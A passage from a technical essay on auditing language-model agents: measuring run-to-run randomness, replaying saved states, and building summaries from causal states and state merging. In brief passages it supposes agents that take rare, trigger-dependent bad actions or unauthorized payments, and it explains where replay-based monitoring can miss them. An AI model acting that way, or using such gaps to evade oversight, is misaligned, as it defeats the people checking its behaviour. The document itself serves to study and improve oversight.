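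Fixing the seed is better than setting the temperature to 0, because temperature 0 changes the agent's policy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two agent programs on 500 software problems, ten times per setting. One model solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature 0.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make the output repeatable either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

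He and colleagues traced the differences to the effect of batch size on rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so other people's traffic acts like a random input to any one user. After the team rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and an improved version of the team's software took 42.

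Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know". They warn that researchers who ignore this will overestimate the model's own uncertainty, because the reported variance includes rounding effects.

Common serving software now offers deterministic modes, but they slow it down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required determinism forced a whole batch of 11 onto slower calculations and cut the total speed by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids much of this slowdown by controlling the sizes of the calculations instead, and is 15–324% faster than the approach of Thinking Machines Lab. Deterministic modes can also fail to make results repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) varied batch size and how the server splits up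 and reuses its work, and found that the deterministic modes of two widely used systems, vLLM and SGLang, still gave mismatched results.

An overseer who uses a model hosted by another company usually can't control any of this. The company may also change the model between replays. To check for such changes, *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) replayed 1,998 saved contexts 20 times each and later repeated the replays for 128 of them. Its two main measures moved by 0.36 and 0.26 points, both within the noise. If unrecorded conditions vary between replays, they add to the variance within states, so the overseer will overestimate residual randomness.

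The grader or labeler can be another source of variation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, separates the variance due to the scenario, the repeated trial and the language model that grades the result. Trials contributed more variance than scenarios on all nine of its measures. An overseer who uses a language model to produce labels can check whether the labeler is inconsistent by having it label the same saved step several times.

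### Variation between whole runs

Rerunning a benchmark replays the agent from the first step, so it shows how uncertain the outcome is at the start but not which later steps are random. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs with the same setup. They calculate that detecting an improvement of two points typically takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36.

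The results also show both kinds of variance, between problems and between runs of the same problem. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on average, and it solved 15.5% of all problems five times in a row. The second figure would be 0.5% if every problem had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, and 34.4% if every problem had a fixed outcome.

Sources of variation don't simply add up over a long run. Turning off sampling did not reduce the variation between runs for any of the six combinations of model and program. At temperature 0, runs of one agent typically diverged at token 56 instead of token 5, but both points are within the first few percent of the run. After that, each run had different text in its context and could take a different course. Comparing the next action is therefore a better way to measure how much each source contributes than comparing the final result.

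The variation is often concentrated in certain tasks. In the replay study by Shen and colleagues, the main agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It always succeeded on 77 and always failed on 28, and the other 45 had mixed results. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range model with the same setup on 32 test cases, of which 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 varied.

Agents can be less consistent on harder or more open-ended work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and operate specialized scientific models, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. Among serious attempts, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, and the rest from differences between configurations.

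Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, while the six pairings' averages differed by at most 0.0095. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents wrote.

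### Restoring a saved state

A replay is reliable only if it starts from an accurate copy of the original state. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by running the recorded commands again in a fresh copy of the environment. After every command, they compared the output and the changed files with the original record, ignoring differences such as timestamps. They reproduced 70 of 94 runs and dropped the rest, which had printed truly random values. Dropping them makes the remaining results more reliable but excludes the environments where outside randomness matters most.

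Other systems save the state directly. *SPROUT* (2026) stores the files and the matching context after each turn, and bans background processes so it doesn't have to save the computer's memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves running programs, including a browser's memory, but has to close network connections. It warns that passing its checks does not prove that the restored state is equivalent when outside services are involved. *DeltaBox* (2026) can restore a state within milliseconds and start many copies from it.

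*Planarian* (2026) can roll back files, programs and even data held by remote services, but it leaves the agent's context unchanged so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. This helps the agent recover from mistakes. An overseer who wants to measure randomness has to restore the context too, because otherwise each attempt will start from a different full state.

The agent's remaining time or steps are also part of the state. Shen and colleagues gave each continuation only the steps that the original run had left, and 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When they restored the full allowance for ten runs, the decisive step moved by more than three steps in four of those runs.

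The computation needed depends on how long each replay runs. If the overseer needs only the next action, replaying 20 states 10 times each takes 200 model responses. Following replays to the end of the task takes much more computation. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per failed run. In the study by He and colleagues, 190 points took 12.7 hours, and they still couldn't reliably identify which steps affected the result.

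### Rare actions and harmless variation

If an action has a 1% chance in a given state, the probability of missing it in $n$ replays is $0.99^n$. To see it at least once with 95% probability, an overseer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 replays. For a small probability $p$, the number is roughly $3/p$.

But if the action has a trigger, more replays from an ordinary state won't reveal it. In the example where one prompt in a hundred mentions fishing, 33 replays of a fishing prompt would give a 95% chance of seeing a bad answer, while the same chance would take about 3,400 randomly drawn prompts. So if a rare bad action has already occurred, the best place to start is the state that produced it. Ten replays from that state would all repeat the action if the state makes it certain, but probably none would if it had a 1% chance. The overseer should not count the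 original occurrence, because it is the reason for choosing that state.

Some variation is real but makes no difference to the overseer. If an agent runs a style check and a test in random order, its choice of which to run first has 1 bit of residual randomness, but every run includes both. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates variation in the sequence of tools from variation in the tools' inputs and in the final wording, and finds that agents repeat the sequence more consistently than the inputs. An overseer concerned about unauthorized payments could ignore the wording, but not the inputs, which include the amount and the recipient.

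It isn't always obvious which differences are harmless. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 that were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. They attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference in wording, but with only one run of each, later randomness could also have caused them. Restarting the agent many times after each phrase would show whether the wording changed its chance of success.

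## How can a summary be built to produce fewer artifacts?

An analyst can use tests and replay to find artifacts in an existing summary, but can avoid many of them while building the summary by grouping steps according to what follows them instead of what they look like.

### Grouping histories by their futures

In 1989, Crutchfield and Young proposed a way to do this for any sequence of observations. Two histories belong together if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next:

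$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h') \quad \text{for futures of every length}$$

The resulting groups are called *causal states*. The idea resembles bisimulation but applies to histories of labels, so it doesn't require access to the full state.

After the fixed-schedule agent's first edit, the rest of the run is test, edit, test, submit. After its first test, the rest is edit, test, submit. The second edit and the second test leave shorter futures still. That makes four causal states before submission, and the next step is certain in each. For the coin-flipping agent, nothing before the latest label affects the future, so it has only two, one after an edit and one after a test. The two agents had the same fitted chain, but their causal states differ:

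| | Fixed-schedule agent | Coin-flipping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Causal states before submission | 4 | 2 |
| Memory needed to keep track of them | 2.32 bits | 1.52 bits |
| Randomness per step | 0 bits | 0.4 bits |

The last two rows assume that each agent starts a new run after submitting, which adds one causal state. The memory is the *statistical complexity*, the entropy of the causal states.

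Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that no summary of the past predicts better than the causal states, and that any summary that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory. If a summary groups two histories that give different probabilities for what comes next, it averages those probabilities. This adds uncertainty, just as it does when a label merges unlike full states, so the summary predicts worse than the full history. A summary that loses no predictive power must therefore keep each of its groups inside a single causal state, and can differ from the causal states only by splitting some of them unnecessarily.

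The present causal state and the next label also determine the next causal state, so the two edits have to stay separate even though a test follows both. If an analyst merged them, an observer who then saw a test would not know whether it was the first test or the second.

The theorems assume that the exact probabilities are known and don't change over time, and that the observer has an unlimited record of the past. An overseer who opens the fixed-schedule agent's log at a random point and sees "test" can't tell which test it is until the next label appears. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such temporary uncertainty in terms of transient causal states, which occur while the observer is still synchronizing with the process.

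The term "causal states" can mislead. *Software in the natural world* notes that these states support conclusions about interventions only if the observer sees the whole system. The three reading agents with different hidden mechanisms have the same causal states because their labels have the same probabilities.

### Merging points with similar futures

Real records contain counts, not exact probabilities, so an analyst has to decide when two futures are similar enough to treat as the same. ATLAS uses the Alergia algorithm for this. Alergia first arranges the runs in a *prefix tree*, where runs share a path until their labels differ. As Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) explain in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, this tree only stores the records and can't describe any other run. Alergia then compares points that have the same label. It merges two points if the counts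 of what follows them are compatible, and if the same is true of all the corresponding later points. Merging shrinks the tree and creates loops, so the result can describe new runs. Finally, the algorithm converts the counts to probabilities.

Suppose $f_1$ of the $n_1$ visits to one point continue in a certain way, and $f_2$ of the $n_2$ visits to another. The usual test keeps the points apart if

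$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right),$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ requires stronger evidence. With $\alpha = 0.05$, eight runs of the fixed-schedule agent are enough to separate its two tests. The two edits then stay apart as well, because the tests that follow them are incompatible.

Smaller differences need far more data. The original reading agent returns to writing after the first page in 50% of cases and after the second in 18%. If each run covers one spell of reading, Alergia would usually merge all the pages into one state with 50 runs, although a chi-square order test would easily detect the difference in the same runs. With 1,000 runs, Alergia would separate the first page from the later ones, which it would merge. The resulting chain has a 0.50 chance of returning to writing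 after the first page and 0.11 after any later page. It predicts that 5.5% of spells last more than 20 pages, compared with a true figure of 6.1% and a prediction of 1.9% from the chain with a single "read" label.

Merrill and Tsilivis note that the result of their merging algorithm can depend on the order in which it compares points. They used it to work out the rules that recurrent neural networks had learned, and merged two points only if the network's internal vectors there were also nearly parallel. The method succeeded on all seven artificial languages in a standard benchmark. Someone with access to an agent's activations could add a similar condition, but it should not replace the comparison of futures, because nearby internal states can soon lead to different behavior, as they did in Kolen's network.

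### Splitting labels when a counterexample is false

*Counterexample-guided refinement* starts with a question about the system and adds only the detail needed to answer it. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to probabilistic systems. Their coarse model keeps each state's transitions as a separate option instead of averaging over the states under a label, and a claim counts as proved only if it holds whichever options occur. For the fixed-schedule agent, "test" would have two options, one that always leads to an edit and one that always leads to a submission, instead of a probability of 1/2 for each.

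Suppose an overseer wants to know whether this agent can submit after a single test:

1. The coarse model allows the path edit, test, submit. The real agent always edits after its first test, so this counterexample is false. The model has combined the way into the first test with the way out of the second. The analyst splits "test" in two.
2. The model still allows the first edit to lead straight to the second test and then to submission, because both edits share a label. This path is impossible too, so the analyst splits "edit".
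3. No path to an early submission remains, which proves that the agent never submits after a single test.

The four resulting states are the agent's causal states. For the coin-flipping agent, the first counterexample would be genuine, and the procedure would stop there.

If the question concerns a probability, one path is often not enough for a counterexample, because the risk may be spread over many unlikely paths. Chadha and Viswanathan show that for some properties even sets of paths or tree-shaped models can't serve as counterexamples, so they use small decision processes. Finding the smallest such process is NP-complete, but a simple algorithm can quickly find one with no unnecessary parts.

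The method requires a precise model of the real system to check counterexamples against, which nobody has for a language-model agent. Replay is a partial substitute, but it can't prove that a rare path is impossible. The finished summary may also be reliable only for the question that produced it. If the overseer had asked whether the agent ever submits without testing, the original labels would have been enough to answer no, so both tests would still share one label.

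### Choosing clusters and history length together

The third route suits continuous measurements. Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2021), in *Maximally predictive states*, treat the last $K$ measurements as one point, sort all such points into $N$ clusters, and count the transitions between clusters. They choose $K$ and $N$ using the entropy rate of the fitted chain,

$$h(N,K) = -\frac{1}{\delta t}\sum_{i,j} \pi_i P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

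where $\delta t$ is the time between measurements, $\pi_i$ is the share of time in cluster $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$.

More clusters preserve more detail, so the estimated entropy rises with the number of clusters, $N$. Once $N$ is so large that most transitions occur too rarely to measure, the estimate can fall. Costa and colleagues use the largest $N$ before this happens. They then lengthen the history until the entropy stops falling, which means that older measurements no longer improve the prediction.

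They tested the method on systems whose full states they knew. In one, a particle moves between two valleys and the observer records only its position. It takes two successive positions to show which way the particle is moving, and the entropy dropped sharply when the history included both. In the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three coordinates, about ten successive values of one coordinate predicted the next step as well as all three coordinates did.

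Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2023), in *A Markovian dynamics for C. elegans behavior across scales*, applied the method to recordings from an earlier study of 12 worms crawling on a plate without food. Each recording lasted 35 minutes at 16 frames a second. They described the worm's posture in each frame by five numbers, then grouped histories of 11 frames, or about 0.7 seconds, into 1,000 clusters. Each cluster led to only about ten others within 0.75 seconds, so about 10,000 of the million possible transitions occurred.

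Simulated worms based on this chain turned and reversed about as often as the real ones and spread out across the plate at similar rates. Costa and colleagues then simplified the chain by grouping clusters that the worms tended to stay among. Two groups matched the straight runs and sharp reorientations that biologists had already described, and further division gave seven interpretable behaviors. Most summaries of agents start with a short list of labels and then count, whereas this study started with many states and merged them according to how the worms moved between them.

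The model still couldn't capture how a worm gradually changes how often it reorients after leaving food, because a chain with fixed probabilities can't represent a rate that drifts during the recording. Costa and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary missing measurements, which a longer history can often replace.

An analyst choosing the history length for an agent could stop too early. The fixed-schedule agent becomes more predictable only once the history reaches three labels, so stopping at the first length that brings no improvement would keep the misleading chain. Trying several longer histories reduces this risk. Text also has no natural measure of distance like the one between two postures, so the clusters would depend on how the analyst represents each step.

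### When a longer history is not enough

*Software in the natural world* offers a way to tell whether a summary needs more memory or different labels. It compares two ways of predicting future labels, one from past labels and the other from past full states. If the full states don't improve the prediction, the labels are *informationally closed*. For the invented agents, with the ones that submit restarting afterwards, the uncertainty that an observer could remove divides as follows:

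| | Removed by a longer label history | Removed only by finer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-schedule agent | 0.40 bits per step | 0 |
| Original reading agent | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Agent that picks files afresh | 0 | 0.35 |
| Scrambling agent | 0 | 0.40 |
| Coin-flipping agent | 0 | 0 |

The fixed-schedule agent's labels are closed, even though its one-step diagram is wrong. Its summary needs only a count of earlier tests. The summary of the agent that picks files afresh needs the file's length instead.

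*Software in the natural world* also defines *causal closure*, where setting the variables at the coarse level is enough to determine what happens at that level. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the electrons in the chip. *Emergence* (2025), a review, reports that causal and informational closure are equivalent. Causal closure matters to an overseer who wants to steer an agent using its labels. If the overseer sends the agent that picks files afresh to "read", what happens next depends partly on which file it picks, and the label doesn't specify that.

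### The cost of exact prediction

The original reading agent has infinitely many causal states, because its chance of writing next changes slightly with every page.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied a more intricate case. Their process, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces one of three tokens at each step. An ideal observer keeps a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of the hidden states and updates it after each token $x$:

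$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The possible values of $\eta$ form a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale, when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token of this process. A linear map from 64 of its internal numbers to the ideal observer's probabilities reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

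Their second process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and only loosely matched differences in next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). Two steps where an agent takes the same next action may therefore differ inside the model in ways that affect later steps. But these were small networks trained on artificial processes, and a language model working on a real task may track its situation less accurately.

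Trained networks can also predict worse than they should. Marzen and Crutchfield (2022), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, tested older types of network on simple random processes. Even after optimization, the networks tended to fall about 5% short of the best possible accuracy. Existing methods reached that accuracy with far less data. So if a network trained on the full log predicts no better than the labels do, that is only weak evidence that the labels omit nothing.

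*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) extends these ideas to systems that respond to actions, specifically simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. An agent learns about its world only through its actions and their results, so it cannot tell many models of the world apart. Rosas and colleagues show that no single model is best for every purpose. The most compact models can use negative "probabilities", which make their states hard to interpret. They recommend a counterpart of causal states, defined for systems with inputs, for studying what an agent could learn, and a model that can run backward for tracing a bad outcome to its origin.

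Summarizing an agent involves a similar choice. The reading agent's three full states are easy to understand, but an observer who sees only the labels can't tell which file the agent is reading. The observer can track the causal states from the labels, but there are infinitely many of them. The chain that separates first pages from later ones is probably the best option for most readers, because it is small and easy to track, though slightly wrong.

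### Finer labels leave fewer counts

Every added distinction divides the same records into smaller groups. With 25 labels and the 174,000 steps in the SWE-agent records, the averages would be:

| Recent labels used | Possible histories | Average steps per history | 95% margin for a probability of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 6,960 | ±1 point |
| 2 | 625 | 278 | ±6 points |
| 3 | 15,625 | 11 | ±29 points |

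Many of these histories never occur, so the common ones have more data than this. The rare ones have less, and they may be the ones an overseer cares about. The worm study had about 34 frames per cluster for each worm.

Very fine labels can also make an agent look more predictable than it is. A state that occurs once has only one observed successor, so the agent seems certain to go there. If an analyst divided the coin-flipping agent's tests so finely that each state occurred twice, half of the states would show two matching tosses. The average estimated entropy would be 0.5 bits, although every toss has 1 bit. With four visits per state, the average would still be 0.78 bits.

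A summary predicts new runs poorly if its labels are so coarse that they mix different situations, or so fine that they capture chance patterns in the old records. A sensible choice is the coarsest summary that predicts new runs about as well as the best one does.

### What a published summary should report

Readers can judge a diagram only if they know how the analyst made it. For the reading agent, a report based on 1,000 spells of reading and checked on 1,000 more might contain the following:

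| | Example |
|---|---|
| Labeling rule | A program labels each step "write", "first page" or "later page" using only the log up to that step. It ignores the length of the file. |
| Task mix | Half of the files are short and half are long. |
| Order test | Knowing earlier labels removes another 0.003 bits per step. |
| Held-out fit | The uncertainty is 0.50 bits per step, compared with 0.58 for a single "read" label. The chain predicts that 5.5% of spells exceed 20 pages, and 6.1% do. |
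| Counts for each branch | Writing follows 500 of 1,000 first pages and 500 of 4,556 later pages. |

The labeling rule should state whether the labeler saw later steps, since hindsight can lead the labeler to put a choice in the wrong place. It should also name any recorded details that the labels leave out, so readers know what else to test. Here the order test finds almost nothing, yet knowing the length of the file would remove another 0.10 bits of uncertainty per step.

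The probabilities depend on the task mix because they are averages over it. If nine in ten files were long, the same agent would have a 0.18 chance of writing after the first page instead of 0.50.

Counts show how much evidence supports each arrow. An arrow's label would be 30% for both 3 visits out of 10 and 300 out of 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the first and 27% to 33% for the second.
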